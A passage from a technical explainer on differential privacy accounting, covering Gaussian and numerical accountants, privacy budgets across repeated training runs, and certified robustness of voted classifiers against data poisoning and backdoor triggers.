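*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) introduced a guarantee stated in terms of μ, the distance between two normal distributions. The paper describes a private computation by its error curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections at each false alarm rate for someone trying to tell neighbouring datasets apart. It classes μ of at most 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline, and 6 as almost no protection.

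A count with sensitivity Δ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has μ = Δ/σ. Its privacy loss is itself normally distributed, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². Sums of independent normal variables are normal, and their means and variances add. For several uses, the total is therefore exactly

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²),

and Dong and colleagues show that this also holds when later uses depend on earlier ones. For the ten counts above, μ is √10/3.73 = 0.85. The formula for δ(ε) given earlier for Gaussian noise then converts μ to ε = 3.6 with no loss.

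Other kinds of noise approach the same form over many uses, because the total loss is a sum of many small random terms and a version of the central limit theorem applies. Dong and colleagues tested ten uses with ε = 1/√10 each and found that the error curve differed from the one for μ = 1 by less than 0.013 at every point.

That is a good approximation, but not a proof. Steinke warns that the standard error bound for the central limit theorem adds a δ of order 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 uses. For equal uses with pure differential privacy, Dong and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like 1/T. In their simulations, it is about 0.1/T when μ is 1, so the error would fall to 10⁻⁵ only after 10,000 uses. Such errors matter particularly for the rare outcomes that backdoor attackers aim for.

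Despite this weakness, Gaussian accounting describes a trained model's privacy much more precisely than a single pair of ε and δ. In *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier for handwritten digits to 97.0% accuracy. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gave ε = 7.10, and the Gaussian approximation, with μ = 1.13, gave ε = 5.07. If a bad outcome has a probability of 0.1% when the training data is clean, an ε of 5.07 allows one poisoned record to raise it to up to 16%, while a μ of 1.13 limits it to 2.5%.

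### Computing the losses numerically

The privacy profile of a computation is the function that gives, for every ε, the smallest δ for which it meets the definition. If Z is the privacy loss for the worst pair of datasets, then

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Z))].

For two randomised answers, the loss is 2 ln 3 with probability 9/16, zero with probability 6/16 and −2 ln 3 with probability 1/16. The profile therefore includes the (ε, δ) pairs (2 ln 3, 0), (ln 3, 0.375) and (0, 0.5). Each pair is a valid guarantee for the same computation but gives only part of the profile.

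A numerical accountant computes the whole profile. It divides the possible losses of one step into a fine grid and records the probability of each. It then combines the steps by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent variables. A fast Fourier transform makes this practical for thousands of steps. The accountant then uses the formula above to compute δ for any ε from the distribution of the total loss. This δ is a proven upper bound if the program rounds every loss up and adds to δ the probability of any tail it cuts off.

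For a complicated step, the program first needs a dominating pair, two distributions that, at every ε, are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs for any two neighbouring datasets. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) explains that tight accounting needs a bound on the whole profile, not just at one value of ε. According to Bok, the libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy include both Rényi and numerical accountants.

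*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies numerical accounting directly to poisoning. To certify predictions, it composes the profile of private training with that of noise added to the input at test time. It describes bounds from Rényi accounting or a single (ε, δ) pair as suboptimal for this purpose.

### How random batches reduce the loss

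A record cannot affect a training step if it is not in that step's batch, so Poisson sampling with probability q reduces the privacy loss from a step that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in its batch.

To see by how much, let A be the probability of a bad result when the planted record is in the batch, and B the probability when it is not. The overall probability is qA + (1 − q)B. Since A is at most e^ε · B + δ, this is at most

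(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · B + qδ.

The step is therefore private with ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ, and a similar calculation covers the opposite direction. With q = 0.00256, an ε of 1 falls to 0.0044, almost in proportion to q. An ε of 8 falls only to 2.2, so sampling cannot make up for very weak noise.

This reduction depends on the batches being unpredictable. If the attacker knows the random seed and can work out which record will enter which batch, he can design his records for particular steps, and the calculation no longer applies. The developer should therefore draw the seed after collecting the data and keep it secret.

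Dong and colleagues point out that a single pair of ε and δ cannot fully describe the effect of sampling. For T steps of DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ, Bu and colleagues combine the error curves and obtain the approximation

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

This applies to Poisson sampling when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. It is accurate when T is large, q√T is moderate and σ is not too small.

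### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 records with an expected batch size of 128, a noise multiplier of 3 and 8 epochs, or passes through the data. Then q = 128/50,000 = 0.00256 and T = 8 × 50,000/128 = 3,125 steps. The formula gives

μ ≈ 0.00256 × √(3,125 × 0.1175) ≈ 0.049.

This corresponds to ε of about 0.16 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Rényi accounting for the same run gives a proven ε of about 0.18, so the approximation is fairly close.

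Most of this protection comes from sampling. If every record took part in every step with the same noise, μ would be √3,125/3 = 18.6. If the developer instead divided the records into fixed batches and used each batch once per epoch, parallel composition would apply within an epoch. Each record would then take part in eight steps, and the total μ would be √8/3 = 0.94, or ε of about 4.1. Poisson sampling uses each record as often as fixed batches do on average, but the attacker cannot know which steps will include a given record.

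Changing the noise multiplier σ has a larger effect on μ when σ is small. Halving σ from 3 to 1.5 roughly doubles μ, to 0.107. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises μ more than fivefold, from 0.19 to 1.05.

### Other ways of forming batches

Many programs draw a random batch of exactly 128 records, which is easier to run efficiently. For such batches, and for an attacker who replaces a record, Bok gives the corresponding limit for numerical accountants. In the worked example, this limit gives a μ of about 0.13. Most of the increase arises because replacing a record doubles the sensitivity.

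Bok also found that Rényi accounting can sometimes give tighter bounds than the supposedly lossless methods in this setting. A numerical accountant needs one pair of distributions that covers the worst case at every ε. For fixed-size batches, it must build that pair by joining two different worst cases, and the resulting error grows with the number of steps. A Rényi accountant needs to cover only one order α at a time, so it can use a less pessimistic pair. In numerical tests, the new Rényi bound became tighter than the lossless ones as the number of steps increased, though not for all settings. A developer with fixed-size batches should therefore run both accountants and report the smaller ε.

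Other recent work looks for batching schemes that are efficient and have a good privacy guarantee. One is random allocation, also known as balls-in-bins, which places each record in a randomly chosen batch. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting* speeds up Rényi accounting for DP-SGD under this scheme and covers training methods that correlate the noise across steps.

*Less Random, More Private* (2026) analyses a scheme called Balanced Iteration Subsampling with Monte Carlo accounting. This method draws many outputs from one of the two distributions, calculates the likelihood ratio for each and uses the ratios to put a confidence interval around δ, so the result has a small statistical risk of error. The calculation can run on ordinary processors, which leaves scarce accelerators free for training.

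### Several records and several uses

A defender against poisoning has to combine the loss over T uses with the loss over k records, which multiplies μ by k. If each use has the same μ, the total is therefore

k · √T · μ,

and an outcome with probability p on clean data can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + k√T · μ).

The total privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of poisoned records, but only with the square root of the number of uses, because each use draws fresh noise. Doubling the number of poisoned records therefore does as much harm as quadrupling the number of uses. If the k records fall into k disjoint parts of the data, each with its own noise, the total is only √k · μ, so an attacker does better to put them all in one part.

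In the worked example, 0.049 already includes all 3,125 steps, so one training run has T = 1 in this formula. The table gives the caps for two clean probabilities.

| Poisoned records | Cap if p = 0.1% | Cap if p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.00013% |
| 10 | 0.47% | 0.0010% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.0081% |
| 50 | 26% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 97% | 56% |
| 250 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The general group-privacy formula, with ε = 0.16 and δ = 10⁻⁵, gives no limit for 50 records when p is 0.1%. But the caps in the table rely on the Gaussian approximation, and extending it to many records magnifies any error in the tails. A defender who needs a proof should use a numerical accountant to analyse the whole group directly, taking into account the number of poisoned records in each batch.

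## Keeping a budget over repeated training runs

A team might retrain a model every month on a growing dataset, try several settings each time and release several of the results. The composition theorems give the total privacy loss for a list of computations, but the team must first decide which computations to include. Its accounting must also allow for settings and budgets chosen along the way, often in response to earlier results. For poisoning, the total privacy loss often overstates the danger, because separate runs mostly give the attacker separate chances, each with its own limit.

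### A ledger for a growing dataset

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that keeps such a ledger. Sage divides incoming data into blocks, for example one per day, and keeps a running total of the privacy budget used for each block. A training run can combine any blocks that have budget left, and Sage adds the run's ε and δ to the total for every block it uses. When a block's total reaches a preset ceiling, Sage retires the block and never trains on it again. New blocks start with a full budget, so training can continue as long as enough new data arrives.

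Each record belongs to one block, so the privacy loss over the whole stream is the largest block total, not the sum over all runs. The ledger in the table uses monthly blocks, a ceiling of ε = 3 and simple addition.

| Run | Data used | Charge | January total | February total | March total | April total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January release | January | 0.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| February release | January–February | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | | |
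| March search over settings | January–March | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | |
| April, first attempt | January–April | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| April, second attempt | February–April | 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

The second April attempt leaves out January, whose total would otherwise have reached 3.25. The team discarded the first attempt but must still count it against the budget, because its result led to the second. Any computation that reads the records and affects a model, a release or a decision counts as a run. This includes accuracy tests on training records, preprocessing statistics, and crashed runs that someone restarts with new settings after looking at the loss curve.

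Sage automates such retries. It starts with a small budget and doubles either the budget or the amount of data until the model passes a private quality test. If it doubles the budget each time, the failed attempts together use at most as much budget as the final one, and the final one uses at most twice what was necessary. The whole search therefore uses at most four times the smallest sufficient budget.

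Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, point out that privacy budget, unlike a processor, can't be reused after a job ends. If several teams share the data, one team's experiments can use up the budget that another needs. *DPack* (2022) schedules training jobs to fit as many as possible within the available budget, where each job may request budget from the most recent blocks of data.

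### Budgets chosen along the way

The usual composition theorems assume that the team fixed the number of computations and their privacy parameters in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for teams that choose these as they go. A privacy filter checks before each run whether that run still fits within a preset budget. A privacy odometer needs no preset budget and gives an upper bound on the privacy loss so far, which holds at every point with high probability.

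Rogers and colleagues prove that simple addition works for both, so the ledger above is valid even though the team chose the budget for April's second attempt after seeing the first. They also show that the same shortcut fails for advanced composition, the theorem in which the loss grows with the square root of the number of runs.

Advanced composition limits the privacy loss after a fixed number of runs, except with a small probability. The loss varies randomly as runs accumulate, so someone who watches it and stops at a high point will exceed the limit more often than the theorem allows. Similarly, an experimenter who runs a significance test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first positive result, gets a false positive about 19% of the time.

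Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer's bound must sometimes be larger than a filter's, because it has to hold at whatever point the runs stop, while a filter only has to enforce one limit. The gap disappears when δ is far below one over the number of records.

Their filter had large constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed this disadvantage with a filter that matches advanced composition, constants included. Before each run, the team adds the run's ε to the list and goes ahead only if

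√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε_i²) + ½ · Σε_i² ≤ ε.

If the runs have their own deltas, the team also has to keep a total for those. The table shows how many runs fit within a total ε of 3 when the filter has δ = 10⁻⁵ and each run has a delta of zero.

| ε of each run | Simple addition | Filter of Whitehouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

For a few full training runs, simple addition allows more. The filter is better for many small computations.

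Numerical accountants, which track the whole distribution of the loss, also need care when a team chooses later budgets after seeing earlier results. Suppose an interviewer has asked someone the randomised-response question once, and the total must not exceed ε = ln 3 with δ = 0.375. She could ask again in the same way, or publish the true answer with probability 0.375. Under exact accounting, either plan stays within the limit if it is fixed in advance. But if she asks again after a "yes" and publishes with probability 0.375 after a "no", the true δ is 0.469. For a respondent with the habit, two "yes" answers contribute 0.375, and a "no" followed by publication contributes another 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094.

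*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Exact accounting is safe for every budget only if any two of the permitted computations, or sequences of them, can be ranked by how private they are. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) also finds that stopping at an exact threshold does not always give the promised guarantee. For computations whose loss is symmetric between the two datasets, Regehr and colleagues prove that ε and δ exceed the budget by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

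Filters based on pure ε, Rényi divergence or μ avoid the problem because each reduces a run to a single number. However, the approximate μ in the DP-SGD worked example is not a proven bound on privacy loss. Regehr and colleagues note that for a simplified DP-SGD step with random sampling, the smallest valid μ is 1/σ, no matter how rarely the step includes the record. A team that adjusts its plans as it goes should therefore add up Rényi divergences at a fixed order α. A team that fixes all its runs and noise levels in advance can still use a numerical accountant.

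Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, track privacy loss separately for each person, based on how much that person's data could affect each computation. In gradient descent, records with larger gradients use up their budget faster. If a planted record has large gradients at every step, its budget runs out sooner, and training then has to continue without it.

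### Choosing the best of many runs

A team that trains ten models and publishes only the best must, in the worst case, count the ε of all ten runs against its privacy budget. Suppose a run with ε = 0.5 misses an accuracy target with probability 50% on one dataset and 30.33% on its neighbour, the largest gap that this ε allows. The best of ten runs misses the target only if all ten do, which has a probability of 0.098% on the first dataset and 0.00066% on the second. The ratio of these probabilities is about 148, or e⁵, which corresponds to ε = 5, the total for ten runs.

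Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found that randomising the number of runs avoids most of this privacy loss. After each run, the team stops with a fixed probability and publishes the best model so far. If that probability is 1/10, the team still makes ten runs on average, but the chance of missing the target is now 9.1% on one dataset and 4.2% on the other. The ratio between these chances falls to 2.2, because most failures now come from stopping early, which is equally likely on both datasets.

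If each run satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, Liu and Talwar prove that this search has a total privacy loss of at most 3ε, however many runs it makes. The bound is 2ε if the team instead fixes a target score in advance and publishes the first model to reach it. Liu and Talwar also show that the factor of two is unavoidable in general.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, reduced the privacy loss without a known target to 2ε by drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution. However, this distribution often gives small numbers; with a mean of ten runs, there is a 27% chance of only one. They also extended the analysis to Rényi accounting, which makes it practical for DP-SGD, and to a Poisson distribution, which rarely gives very small numbers when the mean is ten. In 500 repetitions of a learning-rate search on handwritten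 digits, the Poisson version gave the best accuracy for a given privacy budget.

These guarantees require the team to keep the other models and their scores secret and to choose settings at random, without using earlier results. If developers study every run's loss curve, they have to count every run against the privacy budget. Scoring models on held-out data uses none of the training records' budget, but the held-out records need a budget of their own, and an attacker may have planted some of them.

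Many teams tune without privacy and make only the final run private, which leaves the choice of settings unprotected. Papernot and Steinke trained a simple classifier on 40 points and then added eight outliers to one class. Without the outliers, raising one of the settings reduced accuracy, but with them, the best value for that setting was about 8. An attacker could use this effect to influence the settings of a run whose own guarantee is valid.

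Later work has made private tuning cheaper and more flexible:

- Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random subset and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset, which saves both privacy budget and computation.
- Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, let the candidates have different budgets. The search costs roughly twice the ε of the run it selects, even if it also tried more expensive ones.
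- *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) gives a test for settings that costs only a constant ε, with δ = 0, when it accepts none of them.

*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reserves half of its total μ for choosing the learning rate. Because the squares of μ add up, the final run can still use about 87% of the total.

### Several models, several chances

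For poisoning, the relevant quantity is the probability that the attacker gets what he wants. Suppose a team trains T models from scratch, each with fresh noise and δ = 0, and an attacker with k records wins if any model is bad. Let p be an upper limit on the probability that a run on clean data produces a bad model. By group privacy, each poisoned run produces one with probability at most e^(kε) · p. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. Therefore

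P(at least one bad model) ≤ T · e^(kε) · p.

With T = 10, ε = 0.5, k = 5 and p = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 0.012. If the team composed the epsilons first, the total would be 5 and the group-privacy factor would be e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which gives no limit. Composition is weaker here because it covers every event that depends on the ten models together. The attacker in this example needs only one bad model, so the team can add up the limits for the individual models instead.

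If each run also has a delta, the team adds the slack from group privacy for each run. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this raises the limit from 0.012 to 0.014.

The same limit applies if the team releases only the best of the ten models, since that model can be bad only if at least one candidate is. This holds for any selection rule, even if the attacker has corrupted the scores. The private-selection guarantee is weaker here. If the probability of selecting a bad model on clean data could be as high as Tp = 0.001, a 2ε guarantee limits the probability with poisoned data to 15%, and a 3ε guarantee gives no limit.

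If the team draws the number of runs at random without looking at the data, T is the average number of runs. If the team stops once a model reaches a target, the data can affect the number of runs, so T has to be the maximum number the team would allow.

The union bound does not reduce the total privacy loss for each record, which is still up to ε = 5 by simple addition for someone who sees all ten models. The bound holds even if the attacker sees each model and designs his next records in response, as long as k includes those records and each run draws fresh, secret noise, because what he learned from earlier models doesn't help him predict the new noise.

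### When earlier models affect later ones

The union bound uses a separate guarantee for each model, so a team that builds one model from another has to compose the models' privacy losses before applying it. For example, many teams save computation with a warm start, which begins each month's training from the previous month's weights. If a poisoned record stays in the data, it affects the second model both directly and through the first model's weights. Adding the losses gives a guarantee of 2ε for the second model, 3ε for the third, and so on.

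The table compares the two approaches for the same attacker, with five records present from the first month, ε = 0.5 and p = 10⁻⁴.

| Month | From scratch: cap on any bad model so far | Warm starts: cap on this month's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 0.24% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.37% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.49% | none |
| 10 | 1.2% | none |

Continued fine-tuning adds to the privacy loss only if it reuses the original records. The same is true of distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's answers. A student trained on the teacher's answers to fresh questions has the same guarantee as the teacher for the original records, but if it also trains on those records, the losses add up.

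Averaging the weights of several models also requires composition. The averaged model is a new model that can be bad even if none of the originals is. Averaging cancels some of the noise that limits a planted record's effect, as in the mail-service example.

One training run can also affect the next through the data. Lécuyer and colleagues give the example of a recommendation model that changes what users do, and therefore what data the next model learns from. One poisoned record in the first month could then alter thousands of honest records in the second, so counting only the planted record would make k too small. Composition avoids this problem because the planted record affects users' behaviour only through the first model, so that model's privacy loss already covers its influence on their data. The second model's guarantee is then the composed loss of both runs, or only the first run's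 loss if the second no longer uses the planted record.

### Records that stay and records that arrive late

A poisoned record can affect only models trained after it arrives, so Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, describe attacks by their timing. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last poisoned records. Wang and Feizi assume the attacker can't set the recorded dates directly. An attacker can put any date on his own web page, so a team should date records by when it first saw them.

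For models trained from scratch, the union bound has to cover only the runs that include poisoned records. If the five records in the example arrive in month eight, they can affect only the last three of the ten models. The attack then adds at most 0.37% to the limit, compared with 1.2% if the records had been there from the start.

An attacker who adds one record every month has k = 1 in the first run and k = 10 in the tenth. The team adds up e^(kε) · p with a different k for each run, which gives a limit of 3.7% over ten months. The last run alone accounts for 1.5 percentage points. If the team trains only on the latest five months of data, k never exceeds five and the limit falls to 0.89%. A ceiling of 2.5 in the ledger has the same effect, because at ε = 0.5 per run it retires each month's data after five runs.

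Retiring or deleting a poisoned record protects later models only if the team trains them from scratch on data that earlier models did not influence. Suppose the team uses the five records in the first two runs of a series with warm starts, then deletes them. Their accumulated privacy loss stays at 2ε, so the cap for each later model stays at 1.5% instead of returning to the clean probability of 0.01%. To remove the records' influence, the team has to go back to weights that predate them and replace any data that the affected models helped to shape.

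## Certifying that a prediction cannot be changed

The bounds so far limit how much k poisoned records can raise the probability of a bad outcome, but to use them a defender has to know that probability after clean training. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, the defender can avoid this problem with a certificate, a proof that a given prediction stays the same for every way of poisoning up to k records. To obtain one, the defender trains many private models on the data they have and combines their predictions by vote.

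### From votes to a certificate

The procedure for one test input is as follows:

1. Train n models on the same data with the same private algorithm, drawing fresh noise and fresh batches for each.
2. Run every model on the test input and count the votes for each class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p₁ for the leading class's true vote share and an upper limit p₂ for the runner-up's. The true share is the probability that one more training run would produce a model that votes for the class.
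4. Use group privacy to find the lowest share that k changed records could leave the leader and the highest share they could give the runner-up. With δ = 0, these are e^(−kε) · p₁ and e^(kε) · p₂.
5. Find the largest k for which the leader stays ahead. If p₁ is not above p₂ to begin with, give no certificate.

The certificate remains valid if the defender's data already contains poisoned records, because the guarantee works in both directions. If his dataset and the clean one differ in at most k records, the vote has the same winner on both. The certificate does not prove that the winning class is correct. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate for at least k records.

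The certificate covers only the prediction that wins the vote, so the defender has to use that prediction as the answer. A single model may still disagree with it. Training 1,000 models gives the people in the dataset much weaker privacy than training one, but it does not weaken the certificate, because a vote share estimates how likely a single run is to produce a given prediction.

The confidence limits can also be wrong. At 99.9% confidence, about ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 inputs could rest on a wrong limit.

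### A 90% vote between two classes

Suppose there are two classes, the leader's true share is 90%, and training satisfies ε = 0.1 with δ = 0. Comparing the two bounds in step 4 requires 0.9 · e^(−0.1k) > 0.1 · e^(0.1k), which holds for up to k = 10 records. This comparison ignores the fact that the two shares must add up to 100%, so at k = 11 it allows both to be about 30%. Since the losing class needs half the votes to win, the defender can instead check that its upper bound is below half. This condition, 0.1 · e^(0.1k) < 0.5, holds for up to 16 records.

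A Gaussian guarantee gives a larger certificate than an (ε, δ) guarantee for the DP-SGD run in the earlier worked example, which had μ = 0.049. With k poisoned records, the losing share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + kμ), which stays below one half for k up to 26. A defender who knew only that the same run satisfied ε = 0.16 and δ = 10⁻⁵ could certify just 10 records.

In practice the defender has to estimate the leading prediction's true vote share from a finite number of models. If 900 of 1,000 models vote for it, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on that share is about 86.7%, and using this limit instead of 90% reduces every certificate.

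| Guarantee | Method | Records certified, true share 90% | Records certified, 900 votes of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Compare both classes | 10 | 9 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | Bound the losing class | 16 | 13 |
| μ = 0.049 | Bound the losing class | 26 | 22 |

The number of models also limits how many records can be certified. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower limit is 99.3%, enough for about 50 records at μ = 0.049. Certifying 100 records would take a unanimous vote of about 14 million models. Adding stronger noise covers more records with less computation than training more models, as long as the models remain accurate enough to agree.

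### The first certificates for single predictions

Ma, Zhu and Hsu had bounded only an attacker's average success. In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) used differential privacy to certify individual predictions. They tested the method on three ten-class sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained 1,000 models on the full training set. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 models, each on a subset of 10,000 images.

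The models can vote in two ways. In one, each model names a class. In the other, each model gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the defender averages the scores. Naming a class leaves out how confident the model is, which helps with inputs on which the models are moderately confident. Averaging scores gave the largest certificates for inputs on which the models are very confident.

The table gives the median and the largest number of certified records across the test images, using Rényi accounting. The last column is for bagging, an older method in which each model trains without privacy noise on a random sample of the data. Altering a record counts as two changes.

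| Dataset and network | Named classes | Averaged scores | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 127, 147 | 94, 193 | 80, 80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 89, 147 | 54, 184 | 57, 80 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0, 10 | 0, 12 | 0, 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3, 13 | 3, 17 | 4, 8 |

Liu and colleagues claim certificates more than twice as large as earlier ones. On Fashion-MNIST, they report improvements over bagging of 56% in the median and 130% in the maximum, but the median figure comes from named classes and the maximum from averaged scores. At 80 records, they certified 52.21% of the test images as correct, compared with 27.23% for the best older method.

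The advantage is smaller on MNIST, where voting over disjoint partitions of the data had a median of 118, close to the 127 for named classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, both older methods had a higher median than the private models. Each comparison used the same network for all methods, which sometimes differed from the one a method's inventors had chosen.

### An error in the group bound

The Rényi figures depend on a theorem about groups of records in DP-SGD. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, posted in May 2026, found a mistake in that theorem. Liu and colleagues treated k planted records as one record that enters a batch whenever any of them does, with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. They then assumed that the sum of clipped gradients changes by at most C, the clipping norm, which is the limit for a single record. If three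 planted records enter the same batch, the sum can change by 3C.

Under the faulty formula, 10,000 planted records could do no more harm than a single record that enters every batch. For smaller groups, the error depends on how often planted records land in the same batch. With the worked example's settings (q = 0.00256 and a noise multiplier of 3), a batch has a 22.6% chance of containing at least one of 100 planted records, but only a 2.7% chance of containing two or more. Under the Gaussian approximation, the formula understates the total effect of the 100 records by about 13%.

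The error therefore leaves the larger certificates unproven, but with strong noise the true values are probably not far below the published ones. A second planted record in a batch matters much more when the noise is weak, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, which used a noise multiplier of only 0.2.

The corrected theorem keeps the probability 1 − (1 − q)^k but divides the noise multiplier by k. This is valid because it covers the case in which all k records enter the batch together, although that almost never happens. In the example with a 90% vote, the correction would reduce the certificate from 26 records to about four. A tighter analysis has to weight each possible number of planted records in the batch by its probability.

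### Certificates from the whole privacy profile

*Provable Robustness* does this with privacy profiles, which give the smallest δ for every ε. Let δ(ε) be the profile for datasets that differ in the permitted number of records. The prediction is certified if

max_ε e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest share to which the attacker can push the leader. The second is one minus the highest share he can give the runner-up, so the condition means that the leader stays ahead. The defender can choose the best ε separately for each term, including negative values. With pure differential privacy, a negative ε gives the direct bound on the losing class that raised the certificate from 10 records to 16.

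The paper also treats additions and removals separately. With R changes in total, the attacker may make r additions and R − r removals, which gives R + 1 cases. In each case, the numbers of added and removed records in a batch follow separate binomial distributions. Added records shift the sum of gradients one way and, in the worst case, removed records shift it the other way. A numerical accountant combines the training steps for each case, and the defender keeps the weakest of the R + 1 certificates.

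A single profile for all cases would have to take the worst δ at every ε, even if the worst δ came from different cases at different values of ε. It would describe an attacker who could switch between additions and removals after the fact. The paper illustrates the gain from separating the cases in an example with 100 changes and a noise multiplier of 0.05. The gain is probably small with strong noise, since all cases then look nearly Gaussian and alike.

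The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. The private models start from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and train for 8 to 15 epochs with a noise multiplier of 3, a clipping norm of 1 and an expected batch size of 128. Each record's gradient is averaged over 50 randomly altered copies of the image to improve accuracy. The models keep their batch-normalisation layers frozen at the pretrained statistics, so one record cannot affect another's gradient through them. Freezing the layers gave much better accuracy than replacing them.

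In these tests, the profile method certified more than Rényi accounting did, and training for more epochs weakened the certificates. The certificates do not cover the ImageNet pretraining data, a limit that applies to any private fine-tuning of a public model.

### Voting over disjoint partitions

Deep Partition Aggregation certifies predictions without privacy noise. The defender splits the data into N disjoint parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or removing one record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. With 100 parts and a vote of 90 to 10, the leading class keeps at least 51 votes after 39 such changes.

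*Provable Robustness* restates this method in terms of differential privacy, using a randomised algorithm that picks one of the N parts at random and trains on it. After R changes, the algorithm picks an affected part with probability at most R/N and otherwise behaves exactly as before, so it has ε = 0 and δ = R/N.

A δ of 0.39 would be far too large for privacy, but for a vote it only means that the attacker may control 39% of the voters. This δ grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the general group-privacy bound grows exponentially.

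As in parallel composition, the rule that assigns records to parts must place each record without regard to the others, and replacing one record can affect two parts. If training is deterministic, the vote counts are exact, so the defender does not need confidence limits.

With N parts, the certificate covers fewer than N/2 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. More parts raise this limit but leave less data for each model. Each CIFAR-10 model is trained on 500 images when there are 100 parts, but would have only 50 with 1,000 parts, and few votes would then reach a 90% majority.

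### Triggers on the test input

A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. If the defender counts votes on the triggered image, an ordinary certificate shows that the poisoned records did not change the prediction. But the defender cannot do this before seeing the trigger, and even clean models might misclassify the altered image. A joint certificate is computed from the original image and covers every combination of a dataset with up to R changes and a test image within a distance ρ of the original.

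To obtain one, the defender also adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each pixel of the test image before each model votes. Moving the image by ρ then shifts the noisy image by ρ/s standard deviations. If training has a Gaussian guarantee, the squares add as they do for repeated uses of the data, and the total shift is

√((kμ)² + (ρ/s)²).

In practice, DP-SGD is only approximately Gaussian, so the paper combines the two profiles numerically. For partition voting, it gives the combined profile exactly as R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε), where δ_b(ε) is the profile of the noise on the input.

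The table applies both rules to a case with two classes and a true vote share of 90%. That share now includes the effect of the noise on the input.

| Trigger distance ρ/s | Private training, μ = 0.049 | Voting over 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 records | 39 records |
| 0.5 | 24 records | 30 records |
| 1 | 16 records | 13 records |

At equal vote shares, partition voting certifies more records than private training when the trigger is faint, and fewer when the trigger is stronger. In practice, the vote shares would differ because privacy noise and small training sets reduce agreement by different amounts.

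The permitted triggers are very faint. One MNIST experiment uses a noise level of 0.2 and allows the test image to move by 0.2. If pixels range from 0 to 1, that is enough to brighten a single pixel by a fifth of the range. A white patch of three by three pixels on a black background moves the image by 3. To cover this patch at the same ratio ρ/s, the defender would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every pixel, which would make the digit unreadable.

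The same experiment also limits how far the attacker can alter each training image. The defender adds noise to the training images, so the algorithm often cannot distinguish a slightly altered image from the original. With a change of r and noise of standard deviation s, the two noisy versions can be made to coincide except with probability 2Φ(r/(2s)) − 1, or 38% when r = s. The privacy loss shrinks accordingly. For the proof to hold, r must bound the combined distance over all altered images. If the attacker moves each of k images by r, that distance can reach r√k.

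### Bounding every reachable weight

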